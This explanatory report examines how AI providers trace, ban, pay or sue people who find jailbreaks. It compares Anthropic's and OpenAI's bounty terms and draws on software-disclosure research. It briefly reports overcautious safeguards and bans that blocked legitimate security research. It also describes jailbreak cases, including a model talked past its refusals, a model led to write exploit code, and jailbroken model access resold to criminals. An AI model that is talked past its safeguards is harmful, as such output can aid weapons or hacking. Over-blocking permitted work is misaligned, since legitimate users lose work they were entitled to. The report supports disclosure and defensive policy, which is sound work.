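# Ban, reward or sue: how AI providers respond to people identified as finding jailbreaks

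## What does a provider know after tracing a jailbreak, and what can it do?

Providers, the companies that run public AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude, build safeguards to stop the models from helping with, say, ransomware or a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that makes an AI model give output its safeguards exist to block. Providers train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they use classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan a conversation and cut it off when it looks harmful. People find ways around both, and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, expects this to continue. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its most capable models, that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. So a large provider will eventually have to decide what to do about somebody who has found a jailbreak.

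Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of prohibited requests. Most jailbreaks unlock far less. Anthropic distinguishes between narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and minor ones, which only unlock answers to requests that are probably harmless but that the company blocks out of caution.

People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026, shortly after the release of Claude Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X and claimed to have "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that the method got the model past its conversational refusals but did not bypass the classifiers, that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5,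 and that the rest was general information already in public sources. Under the broad definition above, talking a model out of a refusal does count as a jailbreak, if only a minor one. The disagreement matters in practice because a provider is unlikely to pay for a finding it doesn't consider a jailbreak.

Small findings can also have large effects. That same week, the US government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the model off for everyone until July 1. According to Anthropic, every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

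### How a trace works and where it stops

Tracing means linking a jailbreak to the account or person that found, published or used it. A provider may start from a tip, from a public post that it compares with its records, or from stored conversations, which automated systems search for signs of misuse. Under the rules in *Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps its most capable models' prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and longer during a safety investigation. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that keeping this data lets it research and mitigate jailbreaks.

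Keeping the data matters because one conversation often shows little. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic explains that sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts, which a provider can connect only if it has stored records. Linking accounts is partly inference. In an older case reported in Engadget's *OpenAI bans Chinese accounts using ChatGPT to edit code*, OpenAI described a set of accounts as one network, citing their activity during mainland Chinese business hours, their prompts in Chinese and a volume of use that suggested people were typing by hand.

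A trace can easily fail to identify a person. Thieves use stolen business credentials, so the account belongs to their victim. Some business customers are currently allowed to use even the newest Claude models without Anthropic storing their conversations. A provider also sees only its own traffic, and OpenAI observed in a February 2026 threat report that the people behind a campaign may use different AI models at different stages of their work. If somebody develops a method on a rival's model and then tries it once on Claude, Anthropic has a record of only that last step.

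### Four roles

Even a perfect trace links a person to only one particular act. The discoverer first found a given jailbreak, the publisher put it where others could read it, and the copiers took it from there and tried it. Someone may also have used it to do harm, whether or not they were one of the copiers. One person may have filled several or all of these roles.

In an invented case, account A sends a model about 140 variations of a request on a forbidden topic over two evenings. The last six get answers that the safeguards should have stopped, and A never tries again. Nine days later, account B posts the method on a forum, and within a week a thousand other accounts have used it. The provider works back through its logs and correctly identifies A as the first account to use the method, B as the account that posted it, and the thousand that followed.

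The provider now has a list of acts. A's log would look the same if A were a doctoral student who meant to send in a report but hadn't yet, an insomniac who likes puzzles, or someone who wanted only those six answers. B may be A's friend, A under another name, or a stranger who found the same method independently. Suppose that 900 of the thousand paste in the example from the forum, look at the result and leave. Another 90 use the method for something that the rules forbid but that hurts nobody, such as explicit fiction. The other ten actually want the dangerous answer.

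Banning every account in the trace would close 1,002 accounts to stop ten people, while banning only A would leave those ten free to continue. The provider can read what each account asked for, and a long run of specific follow-up questions is some evidence of harmful intent. But a careful tester also asks such questions, because a jailbreak that yields only vague answers is hardly worth reporting.

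Real methods have more complicated histories than this. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, a researcher at Open Measures, a threat intelligence service, says that people come across jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. Once a dozen people on Discord have each improved a method, it may have no single discoverer, and the account that first got a forbidden answer may just belong to whoever tried the latest version. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that security researchers at ThreatDown found Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot for cybercriminals, reselling jailbroken access to Grok, xAI's model. Customers type their requests into Kriminal.ai, so a trace by xAI would presumably end at the reseller's accounts.

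### Researchers, hobbyists and abusers

People's motives for looking for jailbreaks are separate from which of these roles they end up in. Researchers work in good faith, meaning they test to find or fix flaws and take care to avoid harm. They want the flaw fixed, and usually want something for themselves too, such as a publication, credit, a fee or continued access to the model they study. Hobbyists enjoy beating the safeguard, want standing among others who do it, or want material that the model refuses to give them. Many don't intend to report what they find. Abusers use or sell a jailbreak because they or their customers want the harmful output, so they lose out if the flaw is fixed.

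Providers' rules probably fit hobbyists worse than any other group, since hobbyists mean no particular harm and have no institution to vouch for them. They are also persistent. After Reddit banned a ChatGPT jailbreak forum in December 2025, displaced members were soon filling Discord servers, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology site.

People move between the groups because each label describes what someone wants at a given moment. A hobbyist who hears that companies pay may become a researcher a month later. A researcher whose report goes unanswered may post the method in anger, or sell it. A provider also can't tell the groups apart by the act alone, because penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, do much of what criminals do. In a draft framework for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic wrote that the difference lies in who is doing the work and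 under what authorization. A chat log rarely contains reliable evidence of who the person is or what they are authorized to do.

### What the provider can do

A provider can decide whether to fix a flaw separately from whether to ban or otherwise act against the person who found it. After the Amazon report, Anthropic worked with Amazon on the review and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

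Toward the person there are eight broad responses, and a provider can combine them.

| Response | What the provider does | Who is likely to learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Leaves the account alone | Nobody |
| Warn | Tells the account holder that it has noticed | The account holder |
| Restrict | Slows the account or withholds some functions | The account holder, if they notice |
| Ban | Suspends or closes the account | The account holder and anyone they tell |
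| Pay | Gives money for the finding, under agreed terms | The finder; others only as far as the terms allow |
| Hire | Takes the finder on as employee or contractor | Colleagues, and often the whole field |
| Sue | Brings a civil claim | Everyone, since court filings are normally public |
| Refer to the police | Passes evidence to the authorities | Perhaps nobody until there are charges |

The published rules on misuse cover only part of this range. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn a user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. The policy forbids intentional jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic" and using another account to get around a ban. A person who sets out uninvited to find a jailbreak has therefore already broken the rules by the time one works, whatever they do next. Much the same prompts can earn money if the person first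 applies and is accepted to the company's bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under stated rules. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a novel universal jailbreak to accepted participants who have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic bans too many accounts for anyone to weigh the motives of most of the people behind them. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. The company received 398,000 appeals in those months and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. These figures cover every kind of violation, without a separate count for jailbreaks.

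Providers only sometimes go further and report a user to the police. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) describes a user whose account OpenAI banned in June 2025 without telling the police. In February 2026, Canadian police alleged that she had killed eight people. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a case in which OpenAI, acting on a tip from WhatsApp, banned the accounts of a scam operation in Cambodia and did share its findings with the authorities. Neither was a jailbreak case, but both show how much discretion a company has after it identifies an account.

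### Where the finding goes

Before the provider makes any choices, the discoverer chooses whether and how to disclose the jailbreak. Private disclosure means reporting it only to the provider. In coordinated disclosure, the discoverer reports it to the provider first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Public disclosure means publishing without first giving the provider time to respond. The discoverer may also tell neither the provider nor the public, and instead keep the method for personal use, share it with a small group, sell it, or lose interest.

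Whether the finder publishes a jailbreak or reports it confidentially affects how dangerous it is. One of the four scales in Anthropic's draft framework measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A method that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

People who publish at once reply, from experience with software, that users waiting for a fix rely on a protection that does not work, and only the company and the finder know it. Mysk's *Thoughts on Responsible Disclosure* (2026) concerns privacy leaks in WebKit, Apple's browser engine, that undermined the researchers' own privacy browser. They went public without waiting for Apple because they expected a fix to take many months, if it came at all. They point to another team, which told Apple in June 2025 that its Hide My Email feature could expose the address it was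 supposed to hide. Apple dealt with the problem about 13 months later.

The argument only partly applies to AI models. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within about two weeks of the government's order, so the delay can be short when a provider is under heavy pressure. But the company notes that software flaws are generally easier to patch than jailbreaks. A classifier that stops one technique may miss a variation on it, so a coordinated disclosure planned for "after a fix" has no clear date.

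Silence is the hardest outcome for a provider to observe, because a jailbreak that nobody reports looks the same to it as one that nobody has found. Evidence of unreported jailbreaks sometimes surfaces elsewhere. Researchers for ZeroFox's *Flash Report* saw offers of alleged Claude jailbreaks on a Telegram channel in June 2026, though the offers don't prove that the jailbreaks work. 0DIN, an outside bounty program for AI flaws, claims that it already held eleven working jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the one in the headlines appeared. Nobody seems to have checked this claim, but if it is even roughly right, the person behind the publicized jailbreak was one of several who had found one.

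### The people watching

By the time a trace succeeds, the provider usually has the method as well, since the prompts are in its logs, so it would learn little by paying A for it. Banning A stops one account, which matters little unless A was doing harm. The central difficulty is that the provider's response has a larger effect on whoever finds the next jailbreak. That person will look at what happened to A and expect something similar when choosing whether to report the jailbreak, post it or keep quiet.

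Other users may draw conclusions from a ban without seeing the evidence behind it. In October 2026 OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher known as log4j, about two days after the researcher posted about taking full control of a Samsung television at home. *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"*, an article on the Vietnamese news site CafeF, reports that OpenAI's email gave only the label "Cyber Abuse" and a button for appeals. OpenAI had not confirmed which activity triggered the ban, and log4j denied ever using its models to look for vulnerabilities. Some other users described similar bans, and one asked OpenAI to state whether people may use an ordinary account to analyse and unlock their own devices.

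IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that an OpenAI engineer then wrote on X that reverse engineering alone should not lead to a ban and that the blocks were largely accidental. In the same article, Matt Brown, a security consultant who had met similar restrictions, suggested that overcautious safeguards were pushing him to invest in his own hardware and alternative models. This is one person's remark, and it concerns blocked security work rather than jailbreaks. But when researchers run a model on their own hardware, no provider has logs to trace, and a company learns what they find only if they choose to share it.

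## What do AI companies pay for, and on what terms?

Software companies have for years paid outsiders to share the flaws they find, but paying for jailbreaks is recent. Axios reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that, as of August 2024, no tech company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. That month Anthropic offered testers up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released. By 2026 its top reward had risen to $35,000, and OpenAI's was $50,000.

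Anthropic and OpenAI pay these sums only to people they have admitted beforehand, and only for universal jailbreaks that elicit dangerous biological information. They also run programs for other flaws, on different terms. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI set their own rules, which may differ.

### Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic runs its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program through HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies and collect rewards. People apply through an online form, and Anthropic invites those it accepts. Participants open a developer account under a special HackerOne email address, which presumably helps Anthropic tell their attempts from real attacks. They get free access to a test version that mirrors the company's most advanced public model and its classifiers. They may use it only for authorized testing, which includes jailbreak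 attempts that the usage policy forbids everyone else to make. Anthropic also uses the program to check whether its monitoring notices jailbreaks, so participants' attempts test both the classifiers and the company's ability to trace people.

To earn the reward, a participant has to get the model to give detailed, accurate answers to a set of harmful biological questions that Anthropic shares only with people in the program. Anthropic grades the answers against an internal rubric and pays up to $35,000, on a sliding scale and at its own discretion. A participant whose method gets good answers to most of the questions and vague ones to the rest can't work out the payment in advance.

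The non-disclosure agreement allows participants to say that the program exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's permission, they may not reveal the test questions, anything about the classifiers or models, who else takes part, or any jailbreak, including one that Anthropic has already fixed. Coordinated disclosure normally ends with the finder publishing, but participants in this program may never publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

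This much secrecy is defensible, since an attacker might get a variation on a "fixed" jailbreak past the new classifier. But for an academic who needs a publication, $35,000 may not make up for never being able to publish the result.

The secrecy may also keep a warning from reaching other companies. For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* encourages people to report a problem to every AI company it affects, and Anthropic promises in its public bug bounty rules never to restrict such reports. Anthropic's published summary of the jailbreak program's secrecy terms contains no exception for reports to other companies. A participant who noticed that a method also worked on ChatGPT would apparently have to ask Anthropic before telling OpenAI.

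### Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on June 30, 2026, it also launched a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks, which get the model to help with hacking tasks its classifiers should block. Anthropic invites "security researchers" to submit potential jailbreaks for review. The company did not name a reward, explain who counts as a security researcher or mention whether submitters may publish, either in the post inviting submissions or in the one announcing the relaunch. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, calls the program a bug bounty but gives no sums either. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic pays people who report cyber jailbreaks.

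Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock, and that it would start deploying defenses against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It intends to rank reports using its draft severity scale.

This program appears to accept narrower findings than the biological one, since the invitation doesn't require a universal jailbreak, but it is still limited by subject. The cyber classifiers don't cover scams, cheating in video games or getting past the tests that websites use to keep out bots. Extracting Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model, doesn't count as a finding either, because Anthropic doesn't try to prevent it and publishes the instructions itself.

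Anthropic's public bug bounty pays for flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, but the May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic asks people who find a jailbreak to email enough detail for its staff to reproduce it, and mentions no reward. An older disclosure policy, which Anthropic merged into the public bounty that month, listed the same address for reporting jailbreaks.

The public bounty comes with a safe harbor, a provider's advance promise not to punish people whose research meets stated conditions. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy, but it decides who qualifies. It makes no promise about bans. Jailbreaks are outside the bounty's scope, so it is unclear whether the promise not to sue would protect someone who emailed one in.

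### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI runs a private program much like Anthropic's biological one. In July 2026 it turned a temporary bounty on its GPT-5.5 model into the permanent Bio Bounty Program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The jailbreak must defeat a biosafety challenge that OpenAI has set in advance. The company may also pay smaller amounts for partial success, again at its discretion. Applicants must already have a ChatGPT account and give their name, affiliation and experience. Those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

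Testing on GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, which left only GPT-5.6 in scope under the July terms. OpenAI said it would tell its researchers about later changes, so outsiders may not know which newer models are in scope.

The company's Safety Bug Bounty is open to the public, but OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks when it launched the program in March. It pays for problems such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks somebody else's AI agent, for example to make it leak that person's data. A prompt injection report qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of leaked proprietary information and of ways around its account controls. A person can therefore seek a reward for finding a way to evade an OpenAI ban, but usually not for getting ChatGPT to explain something forbidden.

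OpenAI won't pay for jailbreak results such as rude language or facts that anyone could find with a search engine. It may make exceptions case by case when a flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The need for a discrete fix probably explains much of the companies' reluctance to pay. Jailbreaks are so hard to fix permanently that a company could pay for one phrasing and then receive a slightly different one. Paying only for universal jailbreaks on a fixed set of questions keeps the number of payable findings small.

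The worst security flaws earn much more than any jailbreak. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its maximum bug bounty to nearly $172,000, for exceptional critical flaws (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (Hale, 2026) linked the increase to growing worry about AI attacks. The new maximum is more than three times what the Bio Bounty offered in July. A jailbreak is unlikely to qualify, since OpenAI's regular ChatGPT bounty still excluded jailbreaks that summer, according to El lado del mal.

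### The terms side by side

The table compares what each company has published about its own programs. "Not stated" means the company left the point out of its announcement or public rules. Participants may receive fuller terms after joining.

| Program | Scope | Maximum reward | Who may enter | Right to publish | Protection from a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | No promise stated, but testing on the free model is authorized |
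| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak program | Potential cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Not stated | "Security researchers" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, public bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code; jailbreaks excluded | Nothing for jailbreaks | The public, through HackerOne | After written confirmation from Anthropic | None stated; the safe harbor covers legal action only |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants with a ChatGPT account | Restricted by a non-disclosure agreement | Not stated |
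| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacking, leaks and account abuse; jailbreaks excluded, with rare exceptions | Not stated | The public | Not stated | Not stated |

In these published terms, neither company promises that a person who reports a jailbreak will keep their account. HackerOne has a standard promise for AI research that companies can adopt, but the field for it was blank in Anthropic's May 2026 policy. Participants accepted into Anthropic's biological program have some practical protection because Anthropic has authorized their testing. That protection presumably covers only the test model, and the published terms don't cover participants who try the same prompts on a personal Claude account.

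### What the bounties have found

The best-documented results come from a public challenge that Anthropic held from February 3 to 10, 2025. Participants attacked a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by Anthropic's new Constitutional Classifiers, which follow a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. Each of the eight levels had a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and participants passed a level by getting the model to answer. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single universal one.

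HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, an average of nearly 900 each. Four teams passed every level. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a method that the organizers called borderline-universal, and the other two used multiple jailbreaks. The four teams received a total of $55,000. The two advertised prizes added up to only $30,000, so Anthropic evidently paid for more than the first success of each kind.

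The challenge showed that people outside the company could beat this version of the safeguards within a week when allowed many attempts. On an ordinary account, hundreds of tries at weapons questions could well have led to a ban before any succeeded. HackerOne published a general description of the kinds of technique that worked. Under the current program's rules, a participant would need Anthropic's consent to publish such a description.

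After the challenge, Anthropic announced another bounty in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offering up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was preparing these safeguards to meet its AI Safety Level 3 standard, a set of stricter protections for more capable models. Its 2025 report on those protections lists the bounty program as part of the safeguards plan, together with the classifiers, monitoring and access controls. A company that relies on a bounty as a safeguard has a reason to keep it running even when nobody wins.

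Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran another external bounty. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the company told reporters that testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. On June 30 Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found one. This is encouraging, but 1,000 hours is only about 25 weeks of full-time work for one person, and many more people could try once the model was public. The figure also can't show how much the safeguards have improved since 2025, because the earlier challenge used another model and counted chats instead of hours.

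The 1,000 hours give a rough idea of what the work might pay. If finding a universal jailbreak took that long and earned the full $35,000 that Anthropic now offers for biology, the finder would make $35 an hour. With a one-in-five chance of success, the expected wage would drop to $7. A participant who finishes second with the same method may get nothing, since Anthropic pays only for novel ones. A skilled security consultant would need some other reason to take part, such as curiosity or the free access.

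A search for universal jailbreaks can also miss findings that later prove important. Anthropic classed the method in the Amazon report as minor, so a bounty limited to universal jailbreaks would have paid nothing for it, even though the finding led to Fable 5 going offline.

### Who falls outside the programs

The rules suit people who decide to look for a jailbreak, apply, and wait for an answer before starting. Many people who find jailbreaks do these things in a different order. Suppose the owner of account A in the earlier example, who got six forbidden answers, reads about the bounty a week later and wants to report the method, but the provider has already traced it.

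A's owner may still apply to Anthropic's program. The published terms neither bar people who have broken the usage policy nor offer them amnesty. Applying would tell the company who is behind the account. If Anthropic accepts the application, it still has to decide whether a method already in its own logs counts as novel, a term the program page doesn't define. The method that produced the six answers would also have to work on a set of biological questions that the owner has never seen.

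OpenAI's Bio Bounty also requires applicants to have an existing ChatGPT account, so a ban for jailbreaking could exclude someone who has just shown some talent for the work.

Someone who finds a jailbreak can't safely bargain over it. Anthropic's public bounty rules forbid finders to demand payment as a condition of disclosure, and the company withdraws its safe harbor from anyone who makes threats. This is a sensible guard against extortion, but it also means that someone outside a paying program has to hand over the method first and rely on the company's goodwill.

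People with narrow jailbreaks are probably a much larger group, since Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks and only some harmful ones. Someone who gets Claude to give detailed help with one kind of financial fraud, for example, has a method that isn't universal, is unrelated to biology and falls outside the cyber classifiers. At Anthropic, that person can only write to the email address. At OpenAI, the same finding would have to qualify as one of the rare exceptions in the Safety Bug Bounty. Even a narrow biological jailbreak isn't guaranteed a reward, though OpenAI might treat it as a partial win if the finder were already in the program.

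The secrecy terms exclude others who could otherwise qualify. A university group that has promised its funder open publication can't easily sign Anthropic's agreement. Under those terms, Pliny the Liberator could not have announced the claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. Hobbyists who work under a pseudonym may not want to give OpenAI their name and affiliation, and some have no affiliation.

An outside buyer can purchase some of the findings that the providers decline. 0DIN pays researchers who responsibly disclose jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks of training data, and bases the rewards on severity and impact. That may give somebody with a narrow finding a legitimate place to sell it. But 0DIN doesn't control accounts at Anthropic or OpenAI, so either company could still ban the account the seller used to find the jailbreak.

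## Does a reward lead people to report privately?

Someone who finds a working jailbreak can post it publicly within minutes and have an audience the same day. Reporting it privately takes longer and may bring only an automatic email. Providers hope that a bounty will make private reporting worthwhile.

A bounty's obvious attraction is money, but it can also bring credit if the terms let the finder or the company announce the result. It also puts the finder in touch with someone whose job is to read reports. The company may promise a fix, which matters to researchers who would otherwise publish to force one. Hobbyists may see a fix as a drawback, since they lose a trick they enjoyed using.

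A reward changes what people do only if they were fairly close to undecided. It makes no difference to people who would have reported for free, or to those who care only about an audience and will publish anyway. So a provider can't judge a bounty just by counting reports, because some would have come in without it.

Suppose 40 people find a jailbreak in a year when the provider pays nothing. Ten report privately, 20 publish and ten keep quiet. The next year the provider offers a reward and gets 30 reports. Perhaps all 20 publishers have switched to reporting privately, so no jailbreaks reach the public. Or perhaps the money attracted 20 people who had never looked for jailbreaks, while the publishers went on publishing. The provider's records would show 30 reports in both cases. The provider learns about more flaws either way, but only in the first case has the reward led anyone to report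 privately instead of publishing.

Critics object that some newcomers may keep or sell what they find. An invitation-only program limits this risk. Anthropic's participants work from labelled accounts on a test model, so the company has a record of their attempts even if they never send a report. They could still use their new skills to attack another company's model, where Anthropic has no logs.

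A rising reward also gives people a reason to delay reporting. OpenAI doubled its payment for a universal biological jailbreak in July 2026, so anyone who had held one back since the spring could have gained an extra $25,000 by waiting. Waiting is risky, though, because somebody else may report the same method first or the provider may happen to block it.

### What researchers have measured in software

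*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers about three years of payments for security flaws in Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox browsers. Google paid 501 bounties totaling about $580,000, and Mozilla paid 190 totaling about $570,000. Bounty reports accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each program cost roughly as much as adding one person to the browser's security team.

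Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 for a qualifying flaw. Google's payments averaged less than $1,200, but a few were much larger, and the chance of a big prize may have helped it attract more than two and a half times as many successful reports as Mozilla. The cause is uncertain because the browsers also differed in their code and in how much attention researchers gave them.

The study gives good evidence that outsiders will report many useful flaws for moderate sums, but little evidence about whether they would have published those flaws without payment. Both companies paid throughout the period, so there are no unpaid years for comparison, and the payment records leave out anyone who posted a flaw online or sold it elsewhere. A better test would follow one product from before its bounty began and count public disclosures as well as private reports.

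In *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?* (2017), Maillart, Zhao, Grossklags and colleagues used data from 35 public HackerOne programs to study how bounty hunters move between programs. They found that a hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same program falls quickly, and that companies can hardly raise rewards fast enough to make up for it. Hunters therefore have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programs, where easy flaws remain.

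This shows that hunters respond to their chances of being paid when they choose between bounties. But all the hunters in the data had already chosen to report to companies, so the study can't show whether a bounty draws anyone away from publishing.

The pattern may still apply to AI, because each new model gives jailbreakers a new target. If they behave like software bug hunters, their interest will peak in the days after a release. A provider that opens its reporting program three weeks after launch, as Anthropic did for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, would then miss the busiest period.

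*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad, Elazari and colleagues, 2023) examines what hunters value. Fifty-six hunters listed what they liked and disliked about bounty work, which produced 54 factors. Another 159 people rated how important the factors were, and 24 hunters gave in-depth interviews. Rewards and opportunities to learn were the most important benefits. Hunters chose between programs mainly by scope, the systems and flaws a program covers. Their worst problems were with communication, such as companies that didn't answer or that disputed a finding.

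Reputation was among the least important motives in the survey, which surprised the researchers. But the survey reached people who already hunt for bounties, and someone who mainly wants fame for breaking things has less reason to become one of them, so the result doesn't show that money can easily replace fame.

An older survey, *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016), bears more directly on the choice between reporting and publishing. It came from a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. Of the security researchers who responded, 92% said they generally coordinated disclosure with the company in some form. Those who had gone public instead mostly did so after a company failed to meet their expectations, usually about communication. Only 15% of the researchers expected a bounty, while 70% expected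 regular updates about the flaw.

The researchers were describing their own behavior, and a person who sells flaws to criminals is unlikely to fill in a government survey. Still, if the respondents were roughly honest, a company that pays well but never replies may lose more reports than one that pays nothing but replies within a day.

### Does the threat of publication help?

Private reporting can also have drawbacks. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents a mathematical model in which a public body learns of a flaw, gives the software company a protected period to write a patch, and then publishes the flaw. A longer period leaves users unaware of a flaw that attackers may find by themselves, while a shorter one risks telling attackers about it before there is a patch.

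The company in the model pays for developing the patch but bears only part of the harm that attacks do to its customers, so it tends to release the patch later than would be best for society. The public body can push the company to release it sooner by shortening the protected period, and in some versions of the model the company releases the patch exactly when the period ends. In an extension of the model, more time doesn't always produce a better patch.

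In a 2010 study, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang measured how quickly software companies released patches. Once a flaw was public, the company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment as before. This suggests that publication puts pressure on companies, as people who publish flaws at once have long claimed.

Neither study examines what discoverers want, but both help explain why a researcher might refuse a bounty that forbids publication, since giving up the right to publish means they can no longer pressure the company. A reward with a permanent secrecy clause could get more people to report while weakening the company's reason to act on the reports.

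The model only partly fits AI. Software users have to install a patch, and many are slow to do so, whereas an AI provider can update a classifier for everyone at once. That favours a short protected period. But the model also depends on the patch closing the flaw. If a small variation on a jailbreak still works after the fix, publishing the original gives attackers a starting point, which favours a longer period or publishing fewer details.

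### How jailbreaks change the choice

People disagree about how fixable jailbreaks are. Anthropic considers them harder to patch than software flaws. Google has said that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and relies on the feedback tools in its products instead of a disclosure program. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

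Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, so both would benefit from better treatment of people who do this work. They also know from experience what happens to reports.

Fable 5 offers some support to both sides. Anthropic blocked the technique in the Amazon report within about two weeks. But the fix caused more false alarms, and users had already complained that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The success rate of over 99% applies only to that technique. A researcher deciding whether to report the next jailbreak has to guess whether a promised fix will repair the underlying weakness or only block one technique for a short time.

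Jailbreaks are also easy to copy. A jailbreak may be a piece of text that any reader can paste into a chat window, whereas turning a published software flaw into a working attack often takes skill. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore lead to harm sooner and by less skilled people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks to get help with weapons and attack plans. An AI provider so has more to gain from a private report than a software company usually does.

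The gain is smaller if other people can easily find the same jailbreak or a similar one. Research by one of the two authors combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models it examined. 0DIN, the outside bounty program, counted 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. It had less time to test Fable 5 before the shutdown, which may explain part of the drop from Opus 4.8. With counts this high, a provider can pay for one jailbreak and still have dozens left. The payment is worth most when the report lets the provider block related methods too.

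A single jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. If the finder tells only Anthropic, OpenAI's users stay exposed unless someone passes the warning on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share such information, but a finder can't know whether they will. Publishing has the advantage of warning every affected company on the same day, but it also reveals the method to attackers.

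A central clearinghouse could warn all the affected companies without alerting attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body that would grade reports, notify each affected company, set a limited embargo, and then help the finder publish with credit. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the center's process. Companies can choose not to take part, so a report may still go unanswered.

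Several large companies offer no reward for reporting a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. He didn't publish the method, but a less patient person might have. According to the 2016 survey, this kind of silence is usually why researchers go public.

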